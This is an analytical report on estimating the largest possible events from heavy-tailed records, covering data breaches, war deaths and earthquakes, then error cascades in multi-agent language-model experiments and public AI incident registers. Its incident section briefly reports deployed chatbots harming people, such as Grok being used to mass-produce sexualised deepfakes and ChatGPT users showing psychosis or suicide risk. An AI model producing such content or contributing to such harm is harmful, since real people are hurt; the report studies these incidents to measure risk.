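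They looked for a maximum by fitting the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard curve for values above a high threshold, to the logarithms of the breach sizes. A negative shape parameter means that the distribution has a maximum. For the 50 breaches above about 5.4 million records, the parameter was −0.61 with a standard error of 0.18, which implies a maximum of roughly 210 million records. As they moved the threshold, the estimated maximum stayed close to the largest breaches in the data. They took this as a sign that breaches had already reached a real limit.

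A truncated power law fitted to all 619 breaches agreed. With a cap of 152 million, the truncated law made the data about 200,000 times more probable than a pure power law did. The pure power law, with its best-fitting exponent of 0.51, predicts about ten breaches larger than 152 million, and the record contained none. If the exponent of the truncated law is held at its fitted value of 0.47, the 5% standard excludes any cap above about 250 million, which is a clearer answer than most disaster records give.

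Wheatley and colleagues also let the cap grow over time, because firms were storing more data every year. A growing cap fitted somewhat better than a fixed one, though the likelihood-ratio test was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.08). In their best model, the cap was about 200 million in 2015 and rose by half over the next five years. The exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so large breaches were becoming a bigger share of the total.

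They also warned that the limit might not be valid, because extreme-value theory cannot account for a kind of event that has never appeared in the data. They noted that Facebook alone held personal data on 1.4 billion users.

In September 2016, seven months after the paper's date, Yahoo admitted that attackers had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts in late 2014. In December it announced that another breach, in August 2013, had affected 1 billion accounts. According to the law firm Allens, Yahoo had learned of the 2013 breach only the month before, when an outside security specialist found the accounts on sale for $300,000. DW's *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack* (2017) reports that the total for that breach rose to 3 billion after the telecoms company Verizon had bought Yahoo and investigated further.

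Both breaches had happened during the period that Wheatley and colleagues studied. The one in 2013 was fifteen times their cap and ten times their forecast of the cap for 2020. It exposed more records than all 619 breaches combined, which totaled just under 2 billion. With the exponent they estimated for 2015, raising the cap from 224 million to 3 billion records increases the average size of breaches above 50,000 records from about 6 million to about 32 million.

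The method assumes a fair sample of all breaches, but the record included only breaches that somebody had discovered and disclosed. Better curve-fitting would not have corrected this. A tight estimate of the upper limit can therefore be wrong by a factor of fifteen. The same applies to estimates from any database of AI incidents that depends on firms noticing and reporting their own failures.

### What the later study changed

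Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, repeated the analysis with US data up to September 2017, which included the Yahoo breach. For breaches entered into a database in late 2012, the average delay between breach and entry was 190 days, and one in ten took longer than about 570 days. They found no relation between a breach's size and its delay, so Yahoo's three-year delay may have been bad luck rather than typical of large breaches. But with a tail this heavy, one late entry can overturn the estimate.

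For hacks since 2014, a pure power law fitted significantly worse than either a power law truncated at 3 billion (the size of the largest hack) or a log-normal. The latter two fits were statistically indistinguishable. Because the truncated power law has a maximum and the log-normal does not, the new data no longer showed whether a cap exists.

They still thought a maximum must exist, probably in the tens of billions, and for their forecasts they assumed, rather than estimated, a cap of 10 billion, fifty times the 2016 figure. Their average forecast for the second half of 2018 was 1.6 billion hacked records, about eight times the figure they calculated for a half-year some five years earlier. They describe this as risk worsening by an order of magnitude. But they assumed a cap of 1 billion for the earlier period, and by their formula, raising the cap from 1 billion to 10 billion multiplies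 the average breach by about 4.4. Most of the increase therefore depends on the choice of cap. Hacks did become more frequent, particularly those above a million records, whose number grew by about 19% a year.

### Taking the cap from exposure

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette observe that the largest possible data breach depends on the largest amount of data that anyone holds. Insurers call the amount that could be lost the exposure, and they use it routinely because a fire cannot destroy more than a building's value and a policy does not pay more than its limit. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) notes that such limits sometimes appear only as a deviation among the few largest claims, and recommends testing for them.

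In early 2016, an analyst who looked up Facebook's size would have put the ceiling on breaches at 1.4 billion or more. That is about seven times the statistical cap, but less than half of what Yahoo had already lost. Facebook's figure was for users, whereas Yahoo's was for accounts, and one person can have several. An analyst using this method has to measure exposure in the same unit as the events and check every large holder of data.

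A supplier that serves many firms may hold the largest pool of data. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette cite a survey in which 44% of 600 firms had suffered a significant breach through a supplier. Counting each customer of a cloud provider as a separate pool misses the provider's combined pool, just as counting Windows machines firm by firm would have missed the reach of CrowdStrike's faulty file.

Exposure gives only an upper limit on the size of an event, and events often stay far below it. Large firms had many small breaches as well as a few very large ones. But one breach at Yahoo did reach the limit. According to eWeek's *Yahoo Revises Massive Data Breach Impact from 1B to 3B Users*, the company concluded that "all Yahoo user accounts were affected". Analysts therefore cannot rule out an event that reaches the limit unless they have some reason to think failures would stop earlier, such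 as separate systems for separate groups of customers.

### War deaths and the world's population

A war cannot kill more people than are alive, and Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built that limit into their estimates. A pure power law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average, which makes no sense for deaths. The average of past wars is finite but depends heavily on whether the record happens to include the rare largest ones. Cirillo and Taleb's solution is to stretch the scale so that the limit disappears. If *y* is the number of deaths, *L* the lower threshold and *H* the world's population, they use

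*z* = *L* − *H* · ln[(*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*)]

A war at the lower threshold keeps its size. With a population of 8 billion, a war that kills 80 million people becomes about 80.4 million on the new scale. As *y* approaches the whole population, *z* goes to infinity, so the new scale has no upper limit and the standard power-law methods work on it. Cirillo and Taleb fit the tail on the new scale, convert the fitted curve back, and calculate the average war size it implies, including wars larger than any on record. They call this the shadow mean.

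The chapter on this work in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that the observed average severely underestimates the expected number of deaths, and that the tail exponent is a less noisy guide. It also argues that long gaps between great wars mislead people into thinking the risk has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb found no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years.

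For the wars that Clauset and colleagues analysed, the choice of ceiling can change the estimated average intensity threefold. They measured intensity as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries fighting, so it cannot exceed 10,000. The most intense war in the record reached 382. Above an intensity of 2.1, their fit is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. If the power law stopped at 382, the average war above 2.1 would have an intensity of about 19. If it continued to 10,000, the average would be about 57. The record can't distinguish these two ceilings, because even a power law with no ceiling predicts fewer than two wars above 382.

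One could object that by setting the limit at the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb's method assumes what is in dispute, that the power law continues through sizes nobody has observed. If wars usually end for other reasons, such as exhaustion or the loss of an army, their sizes have a damping cutoff and the shadow mean is too high. The method is best seen as a calculation of what follows if only the hard ceiling stops a war.

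Historical data are also unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb point out that estimates of a fall in China's population after a rebellion came from the tax census, and that the recorded fall may partly reflect a shortage of surveyors and tax collectors. They devote a section to how such errors affect their results.

### Earthquakes and linked faults

Earthquakes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, in which they become roughly ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. Seismologists estimating a region's largest possible magnitude usually have a catalogue covering about a century. Suppose it contains 100 earthquakes above magnitude 5, the largest of which was 6.7. The law predicts 100 × 10^(−1.7), or about two, larger ones, so the chance of seeing none is 14%. The catalogue is therefore compatible with a maximum of 6.8 or of 9.

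Recording smaller earthquakes with better instruments doesn't fix this. Lowering the threshold to magnitude 4 gives ten times as many events, but each is one-tenth as likely to exceed 6.7, so the expected number that do is still two. The extra events improve the estimate of the exponent but add almost no information about the maximum. Learning more about the maximum requires waiting longer or finding a different kind of evidence.

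Geology provides a different kind of evidence. A longer rupture makes a larger earthquake, so seismologists measure the faults and work out how much of them could break at once. This is the exposure method again. The longest single fault sets the limit unless a rupture can jump from one fault to another, in which case the limit depends on the longest chain of faults that lie close enough together.

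The third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, which the US Geological Survey and its partners produced in the 2010s, allowed such jumps much more widely than its predecessor. This raised the estimated rate of the largest earthquakes and lowered the rate of moderate ones. Faults build up strain at a rate that geologists can estimate, and earthquakes have to release it in the long run. By the standard formula, a magnitude 8 earthquake releases about 90 times as much as a magnitude 6.7 earthquake, so a few more very large earthquakes use up strain that many moderate ones would otherwise have released. Similarly, in the sandpile models, small avalanches are more common when large ones are rarer.

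The forecast changed largely because seismologists changed their assumptions about links between faults. Someone who knows how AI systems have failed within separate sectors faces a similar problem in predicting what will happen once the sectors are connected. The drop in moderate events may not carry over to AI systems, though. Software failures don't have to add up to a fixed total over time, so connecting systems could make the largest failures more common without making moderate ones rarer.

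### A procedure for a new and growing system

An analyst with a short record from a system that is still growing could work as follows.

1. Choose the unit of size and count the hard ceiling in that unit. Treat everything that depends on one supplier as a single pool, and repeat the count whenever the system gains a large user or a link to another system.
2. Find out how events get into the record, how long that takes, and who could keep one out. If the largest events could be missing, no fit to the record can give a trustworthy cap.
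3. Fit a pure power law, a truncated one and a log-normal above a threshold, and keep every form that the tests do not reject. With fewer than about 100 events, this will often be all of them. (The same applies to fits on cascades among AI agents.)
4. Calculate how many events larger than the largest one seen the pure power law predicts. If the number is below three, the record sets no upper limit, and the report should not give one.
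5. If the system has changed size, compare the largest events from its smaller and larger periods, both in raw numbers and as shares of the system at the time. Steady raw sizes point to a damping cutoff and growing ones to a finite-size cutoff, provided that each period has enough events.
6. Calculate the chance of an unacceptable event twice, with the cap at the largest event seen and with the cap at the hard ceiling. If the decision is the same both times, the cap doesn't matter. If it differs, more curve-fitting will not help, and the analyst needs evidence on how failures spread, such as a measured branching ratio or tests of the same system at several sizes.

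## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can run a group of AI agents thousands of times and change its size or links between runs, which they can't do with a power grid. The agents are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which work on a task over several steps and read one another's messages. Several recent studies measured how far reasoning, preferences or false claims spread in such groups. Only one varied the number of agents over a wide range, and it counted steps of reasoning rather than failures.

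### Groups of 8 to 512 agents

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, gave groups of 8 to 512 agents tasks from four standard tests of question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment. In some groups messages passed along a chain, in others they went through a central agent, and in others every agent could write to every other. The experiment took about 98,000 runs of 20 steps each and recorded more than 1.5 million events.

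A claim is any intermediate result, and an event is an action an agent takes on a claim. An agent can revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others, or delegate part of the work to another agent. A cascade is all the events that follow from one original claim, and its size is the number of those events. The size doesn't depend on whether the original claim was wrong, so a cascade of 500 events may be 500 steps of useful work.

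Cascade sizes followed a truncated power law, which fitted better than a pure power law or a log-normal. The density exponents lay between 2 and 3 for all five quantities that Venkatesh and Cui measured. For whole cascades the exponent was 2.22, so the chance of a cascade larger than *s* falls roughly as *s*^(−1.22). The simple branching process in the theory section has a much heavier tail at the critical point, *s*^(−0.5), so the exponent does not support Venkatesh and Cui's suggestion that the groups operate near that point.

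The average size of the largest cascade rose as *N*^0.85, where *N* is the number of agents, while the largest number of claims that one agent merged at once rose only as *N*^0.42. Going from 8 agents to 512 therefore multiplies the largest cascade by about 34 and the largest merge by about 6. The largest cascade overall had 1,320 actions.

Venkatesh and Cui also gave larger groups more tasks to keep the agents busy. By their formula, a group of 8 gets 5 tasks and a group of 512 gets 105. Some of these tasks depend on one another, so a larger group also works on a larger connected problem. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 512 agents would produce longer cascades than 8 on the same work. It is closer to two firms connecting their agents, with each firm bringing its own tasks.

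### Whether the cutoff moved

The largest cascade can grow even if the cutoff stays the same. The largest of *n* events from a power law with exponent *a* typically grows as *n*^(1/*a*), because a rare large event is more likely to appear among more events. Venkatesh and Cui apply this formula to their exponent and predict growth of *N*^0.82, close to the 0.85 they measured. They conclude that the growth follows from the heavy tail. If that is the whole explanation, larger groups have larger maxima because they produce more cascades, and any single cascade is no more likely to be large than in a smaller group.

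That explanation requires the number of cascades to grow in proportion to the number of agents, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's totals. One table lists about 170,000 whole cascades and another 411,300, or roughly two and four per run. If the number were proportional to group size, runs with 8 agents would have averaged only about 0.1 or 0.2 cascades each, but any run that does some work starts at least one. The number of cascades therefore probably grew more slowly than the number of agents, in which case chance alone would have produced slower growth than the experiment found.

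The fitted cutoff is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. A single fit to all the GPT-4o-mini data gives a cutoff of 57 actions. With that cutoff and an exponent of 2.22, the odds are far below one in a million that any of the roughly 123,000 cascades in the tail would reach 1,320 actions. Either the largest groups had a much higher cutoff than the smallest ones, or the truncated power law has the wrong shape for these data. Separate fits for each group size could show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't tabulate the cutoff by group size. It does plot the exponent for each size, which stabilizes from about 64 agents.

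The growth therefore suggests but does not establish a cutoff that rises with the number of agents. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cutoff to limits on how much text each agent can read and write and on the effort of coordinating. Those limits apply to each agent, so a larger group has more total capacity for a long cascade. However, every group had the same limit of 20 steps, which could have stopped cascades that would otherwise have continued.

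The same study shows more directly that links can move the cutoff. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Layout | Fitted cutoff (actions) | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 23 | 43% |
| Hierarchy | 35 | 53% |
| Star (one central agent) | 44 | 47% |
| Fully connected | 61 | 48% |

The fully connected groups had a cutoff almost three times as high as the chains did, even though the range of group sizes was the same in every row. The cutoff also depended on the model. For the weakest of the four models tested, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the cutoff was only 9 and the longest cascade had 440 actions.

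### Large cascades and failed tasks

Long cascades often ended in failure. Groups solved the most tasks at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the runs in the most active range failed. The failed runs in that range contained more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Small groups and short cascades had 0.21 merges for every action that opened new work, while the largest 1% of cascades in groups of 512 had 0.07. In large groups, agents opened new lines of argument faster than they settled old ones.

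Hard tasks could explain this pattern, because they might cause both long arguments and wrong answers. To test whether unsettled work itself does harm, Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that makes agents merge the open branches of a cascade once too many have built up. Task success improved by 2% to 12%, with the largest gains on planning tasks in densely linked groups, where the imbalance had been worst. The rule made large cascades smaller, although they still grew with the size of the group. This result is better evidence of harm than the correlation, and it also means a designer can lower the cutoff without removing links or agents.

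This study counts a failure as one wrong answer from the group as a whole, so its results cannot show how many agents a single error affects, or whether that number grows with group size.

### Errors that persist in a single agent

An agent working alone can also have a cascade, because a mistake at one step can spoil later steps. The length of the task then plays the role of system size. Song and Cai (2027) measured such cascades in *World Model Science*, a paper for a May 2027 conference. At each step, they scored the mismatch between the state that an agent's actions imply and the true state, such as the contents of a shop's database. A cascade is an unbroken run of steps with a mismatch above a set threshold, and its size is the sum of the scores, so a mismatch of 0.5 that lasts 40 steps has a size of 20.

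In a controlled puzzle, the largest cascade rose from 7 to 490 as Song and Cai made the task longer. They treat this as a cutoff that scales with task length, but a simpler mechanism would also produce it. If an agent cannot repair a mistake, the cascade lasts until the task ends and reaches the largest size the task allows. A longer task then produces a larger cascade even if nothing spreads.

Song and Cai found signs of such persistence in a simulated shop where agents handled customer requests. Errors clustered far more than they would if each step had an independent chance of going wrong. But a model with only two states, right and wrong, and a tendency to stay in the current one reproduced much of the clustering. That model has a damping cutoff, because an error has the same chance of ending at every step and so its typical duration does not depend on the length of the task. Truncated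 power laws and log-normals also fitted the shop data better than a pure power law, but those fits do not show which kind of cutoff applies.

Other tests found errors that were short-lived or limited. In simulated household tasks, an agent had an estimated 0.97 chance of leaving a wrong belief but also a 0.82 chance of leaving a successful state, so the agents were unstable rather than reliably self-correcting. In the puzzle, Song and Cai also varied how many layers of earlier results a step depended on. The average drift between pairs of runs was 0.12 with one layer, rose to 1.9 with two, and stayed there with four, six and eight. In every case, the drift stopped growing after about 7 to 12 steps.

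An agent that has lost track of the true state can still take steps that look correct. Song and Cai measured this as the gap between the validity of the current action and the accuracy of the agent's overall picture. The gap is 1 when every action is valid and the picture is entirely wrong. On general assistant tasks it reached 0.857 at the points where agents drew intermediate conclusions, and on airline bookings it was between 0.62 and 0.68. In a group, an agent that checks only whether another agent's steps are valid would pass such errors on.

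After 22 experiments, Song and Cai conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime. One reason is that pressure predicted failure much better when they added it artificially. In the puzzle, the amount of added pressure separated runs that collapsed from runs that did not with 98% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. In the shop, naturally occurring signs of pressure scored 62%, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well. In other laboratory work too, failures that experimenters cause may therefore follow much more regular patterns than failures that arise in use.

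### Three agents that judge each other

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, had three copies of a DeepSeek model judge one another's answers. Each agent chose among five styles of reasoning, such as working step by step or citing evidence, and used a style more often after a judge preferred an answer written in it. The judges had different instructions about what makes a good answer. The agents could therefore spread a preference for one style, which is not an error.

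Liu first arranged the agents in a chain, where one agent judged the next for 20 rounds, and that agent then judged another. Liu measured influence as the relative change in the judged agent's preferences. Over four repetitions, the product of the influences along three hops averaged 0.0126, so about 1% of the original influence would remain at the end of the chain. When all three agents judged one another, Liu estimated a growth factor of 1.39 per round, which would amplify a small initial preference.

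The two results come from similar measurements combined in different ways. The six influences between pairs of agents averaged about 0.2. For a chain, the method multiplies them, giving 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. In the linked group, each agent keeps its own preference and hears from two others, which gives roughly 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Liu acknowledges that the 1 comes from assuming an agent never loses a preference it has acquired, so the factor can't fall below 1 whatever the experiment finds. The measured part is the remaining 0.39. The preference grows only if this exceeds the share of an acquired preference that agents lose in each round, which Liu did not measure.

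Random drift also accounts for much of the 0.39. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the growth factor was still about 1.19, and statistical tests could not distinguish the individual influences of real judges from those of the coins. A direct test with all three agents linked found very small amplification, with the diversity of styles falling by 0.9% to 1.6% over 20 rounds. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that loops of mutual influence strengthen a preference and chains weaken it than it is of the size of these effects.

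Extra links also reduced influence when an agent combined the input from them. When three judges voted on each pair of answers instead of one judge deciding, influence on the judged agent fell by an average of 69%. The three judges had nearly identical preferences, so Liu attributes the reduction to averaging rather than diversity. More links can therefore make a group more or less open to influence, depending on whether each agent follows its contacts one at a time or waits for a majority.

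### Six agents with more and more neighbours

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ran a cleaner test of links with six copies of one model, grok-4.3. Each agent had to answer a two-choice question about a fictional situation. One agent started with a false answer and shared it with its neighbours, and any agent that adopted it passed it on. Each agent had two, four or five neighbours; with five, every agent was connected to every other.

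| Neighbours per agent | Average number convinced directly by the first agent | Share of the other five agents that ended up wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The middle column covers 36 questions, and the last covers the 12 on which Niu and colleagues let the false answer spread until it stopped. An exposed agent adopted the false answer one time in three at every level of connection, so the extra links spread it further only by exposing more agents. This matches the theory section's assumption of a fixed chance of crossing each link.

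The spread stopped rising between four and five neighbours because, when each agent had four, the false answer had already reached every agent that would adopt it. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability rating, and in all 420 decisions the model followed whichever source had the higher rating. The false report had a rating of 0.80, and only two of the six private sources were rated lower. At most two agents could therefore be persuaded, or one if the agent that started with the false answer was one of the two. Averaged over the possible arrangements, that is exactly a third of the other five agents. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether the model follows instructions, and they do not use it to estimate how often errors spread among agents in general.

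The result would be different if thousands of agents followed the same rule, each with a few randomly chosen neighbours. An agent that has just adopted the claim has already heard from one neighbour, so it can convince, on average, a third of the others. The branching ratio is therefore 1/3 with two neighbours, exactly 1 with four, and 4/3 with five. With two neighbours, the false answer would die out quickly. With five, it could reach a fixed share of all agents, though never more than a third. Going from four to five neighbours, which made no difference to the final spread among six agents, would then take the group across the critical point.

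### When more links do not mean more spread

Niu and colleagues also show that adding links does not always raise the branching ratio. If each neighbour receives a full-strength message, every additional neighbour adds to the spread. If the sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbours, much as in the sandpile, each gets a weaker share as neighbours are added, and the branching ratio stays the same.

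Ordinary messages, which agents can copy freely, fit the first case better. The second would fit agents that must divide limited effort among their contacts, for example by working through a problem with one colleague at a time. Even then, a fixed branching ratio does not fully determine how far a claim spreads. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents with a fixed amount of influence per sender and a two-in-three chance that an exposed agent accepts the claim. The probability that the claim reached at least seven agents varied between 16% and 28% with the number of neighbours.

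With full-strength messages, adding links makes agents more accurate but also helps errors spread. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, their errors are independent, and each takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. Each agent then needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. In the same illustration, if a third of the agents exposed to a false claim accept it, the branching ratio is 0.04 times the number of neighbours, so it reaches 1 at 25 neighbours. With 16 to 24 neighbours, agents reach 90% accuracy and errors still die out. If two-thirds of exposed agents accept the claim, the ratio is already 1.28 at 16 neighbours, so no network achieves both.

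The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes agents make independent errors. Agents that run on one model share blind spots, so they would need more links to reach the same accuracy, or might never reach it. The range in which the group is both accurate and safe would then shrink or vanish. However, an earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues, which Niu and colleagues cite, found that moderately sparse networks could suppress errors and still pass on useful information.

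### False claims that reach almost every agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Spark to Fire* that a false claim usually reached nearly the whole group of agents. They tracked a single false claim through the rounds of a conversation in six widely used software frameworks for coordinating agents. They counted an agent as affected if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

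They then fitted a model of spread with two quantities: the chance per round that an affected agent causes a given neighbour to adopt the claim, and the chance per round that an affected agent drops the claim.

| Layout | Chance of passing the claim on | Chance of dropping it | Final share of agents affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
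| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The agents almost never gave up a false claim once they had built on it. Liu's experiment, which dealt with preferences instead of claims, did not provide this rate. In the model of Xie and colleagues, a claim grows at first if the chance of passing it on, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are linked, exceeds the chance of dropping it. In the mesh, the chance of passing the claim on is about 15 times the chance of dropping it, even before multiplying by the measure of link density. Such a group is far above the critical point, and only its size limits the spread.

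Layout affected the outcome less than one might expect. Each link in the mesh was much less likely to carry the claim than a link in the layers, but the mesh has more links, and the claim still reached 98% of agents. When agents in the same layer were linked to each other, the claim spread to 82% of agents instead of 92% and was more likely to be dropped. Communicating within a layer may have helped agents catch more errors, but two layouts are too few to establish that. Xie and colleagues also list sensitivity to hub agents among the weaknesses of these systems, along with the difficulty of correcting a group once it has agreed on something false.

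The chain here behaved quite differently from the one in Liu's experiment, where only about 1% of an influence survived three hops, probably because the agents passed along different things. A judge's preference for one style of answer shifts another agent's habits a little, whereas a false statement in text that an agent has been told to build on becomes a premise of its next answer, and the agent after that receives it as an established result. AI agents therefore have no single branching ratio, because the ratio depends on the kind of error as well as on the links.

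Checks can reduce the ratio. Xie and colleagues added a software layer that traces where each claim in a message came from and intervenes when a doubtful one starts to spread. It prevented the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs, without changing how the agents were connected. The large cascades in these experiments therefore depend on the absence of such checks. Laboratory experiments can't show whether deployed systems have them.

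### What small groups can and cannot show

Groups of three or six agents are too small to have a measurable cutoff, and even 512 agents may be too few. By the theory section's formulas, the cutoff for 512 agents at the critical point is about 64. Damping sets a lower cutoff only if the branching ratio is below about 0.83. In a group of 512 with a ratio of 0.9, size would therefore appear to limit the cascades, although in a much larger group with the same ratio they would die out on their own.

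Experiments with small groups can also miss a threshold. Liu describes another study of AI agents in which small populations resisted a shared preference and larger ones adopted it. If such critical sizes are common, a safe result with ten agents is weak evidence that a thousand would be safe.

Nearly all the experiments gave every agent in a group the same model, so they cannot distinguish a cascade from a common-cause failure with full confidence. Six copies of grok-4.3 that always apply the same rule will all accept the same false report if they have the same private information. Liu ran one mixed group, with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, which had a growth factor of 1.30, compared with 1.39 for the three DeepSeek copies. Coin flips produced 1.19, so that difference is too small to show whether diversity helps.

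GPT-4o-mini, the main model in the largest experiment, is well behind the models that firms deploy in late 2026, and Venkatesh and Cui found that stronger models sustained longer cascades. But a stronger model may also be better at noticing mistakes, so longer chains of reasoning do not necessarily carry errors further. No experiment here separates these two effects.

The tasks were puzzles, test questions and simulated shops, and nobody lost money or came to harm. In real use, a firm that sees its agents lose money can switch them off, which would end cascades that ran to completion in the laboratory. But the agents can also send payments, change databases and install software, so an error can spread through the systems they act on as well as through their messages. The experiments measured neither effect. They show that errors can spread between agents and that links can increase the spread,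 but not how large the harm could become.

### A proper test of finite-size scaling

To find out whether the size of a group sets the limit on failures, an experimenter would have to count failures, at several sizes, with everything else held fixed. The theory section predicts roughly these limits for a well-mixed group, in numbers of agents that one initial error affects:

| Number of agents | Branching ratio 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
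| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| 4,096 | 43 | 190 | 260 | 720 |
| 16,384 | 43 | 190 | 650 | 2,900 |

The caveats on the theory section's table of joined systems also apply to these figures. At 256 agents, the four cases are almost indistinguishable. They become distinguishable only with thousands of agents, and no group in these studies was that large.

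The experiment would start each run with one error and record how many agents end up acting on it. Each agent would have the same number of neighbours and the same amount of work at every group size, unlike in the study of Venkatesh and Cui, where larger groups also worked on a larger connected problem. Each group size would need the same number of cascades, because a larger sample tends to contain a larger maximum. The runs would have to continue until the error stopped spreading, since a fixed number of steps would itself limit cascade size. A few runs at each group size without messages between agents would show how many agents make the same mistake independently, and the experimenter could subtract that number from the measured cascade sizes.

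About 1,000 runs per size would be a reasonable start. At the critical point, some 5% of cascades exceed 260 agents if nothing cuts them short, so 1,000 runs with 4,096 agents would give up to 50 cascades that large. Niu and colleagues used about 1,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per decision. At that rate, the whole experiment would take about 22 billion tokens if every agent made one decision per run. Consulting an agent only when the false claim reaches it, as they did, would take far fewer tokens, but the agents would then have no other work in which to notice or correct the error.

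The experimenter could then rescale the cascade sizes, as Yadav and colleagues did for sandpiles. Curves for different system sizes that coincide only after rescaling would suggest a finite-size cutoff, while raw curves that already coincide at the larger sizes would suggest damping. The experimenter could also estimate the branching ratio directly by counting how many agents each affected agent convinces, and this estimate should agree with the result from the curves.

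To test what happens when two sectors connect, the experimenter could then join two groups of several thousand agents and vary the number of links between them. In one version, each new link would be added to the existing ones, and in the other it would replace a link inside a group, as in the control that Brummitt and colleagues ran with sandpiles. If the largest failures grew only in the first version, the cause would be the greater density of links and not the merger itself. Repeating both versions with a different model in each group would show how much of the joint failure comes from the groups sharing a model.

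## Deployed AI: incident sizes and links between sectors

Measuring how large AI failures get in ordinary use requires knowing how many people or systems each failure reached and whether it caused others. Several organisations keep lists of AI failures, but none of the main lists records which failures caused others, and their editors often can't find out how many people a failure affected.

### What the registers count

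The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain that the database's editors include any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The editors work mainly from news stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures, which often omit how many people were harmed.

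Researchers at MIT run a tracker that rates incidents from the AI Incident Database by type and severity. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards. A third public register, AIAAIC, collects incidents and controversies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merged the records of the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, combined the duplicates, and arrived at 1,901 incidents. Its coding scheme has four labels, covering things such as the type of risk and the organisation responsible, but none for the size of an incident or whether it led to another.

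The registers contain only incidents that became public. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) identifies reporting bias as a key limitation of studies based on them, though it considers the incidents suitable for testing lists of risks. That is fair for a study of which kinds of harm occur, but an estimate of the largest possible event is much more sensitive to missing entries, as the two Yahoo breaches showed.

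Incident sizes also depend on how editors group events into entries. Paeth and colleagues describe systems that repeat the same failure many times, such as a translation tool that offends many users separately. One entry in the database covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. This counts as one large event, but it would count as more than a dozen small ones if each accident had its own entry. The largest events determine where a fitted curve ends, so an editor can move the estimated cutoff by merging or splitting a few entries.

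In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. Paeth and colleagues note that the scandal's start and end are unclear, and that it could be counted as one incident or as one per family. As a single incident, it would be among the largest in the database.

### How the registers grade severity

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model rates every incident in 13 categories of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Mylius, who built the original tool, reported in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that, based on spot checks, about a fifth of incidents may have a rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now says its model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two individual experts agree with each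 other.

More accurate ratings would still not give a distribution of sizes, because the levels are ranks. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a version of the tracker with 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only 10 had a rating of 5. If financial harm follows a power law, those ten incidents imply an exponent *a* of about 0.73 when the top level begins at 1,000 times the smallest harm, and 0.36 when it begins at a million times the smallest harm. Both exponents are below 1, so the average harm would depend mostly on the cap, which can't be determined from the ratings.

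The names of the levels don't show where each level begins. In a related scale from MIT FutureTech, which experts used to judge future risks, "catastrophic" financial harm starts at $100 billion and catastrophic physical harm at a million deaths. It is very unlikely that ten recorded AI incidents each cost $100 billion, so the tracker's top level almost certainly begins much lower. An older scale in the AI Incident Database has the further problem of rating near misses the same as actual harm, so an incident counts as severe if it killed a small number of people or almost did.

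Some large harms do not reach the upper severity levels. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of rules for escalating serious incidents to ten real cases, using MIT's severity levels. One case was the sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Another was psychological harm among ChatGPT users. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 of them show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts in a given week. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any. They escalated only after Gomez and colleagues grouped many small harms and judged them as one.

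The second figure also indicates one provider's reach. OpenAI said those users made up 0.07% of its weekly total, which implies roughly 700 million weekly users, or about one in eleven people worldwide. A fault in the model could in principle reach all of them without spreading from one user to another.

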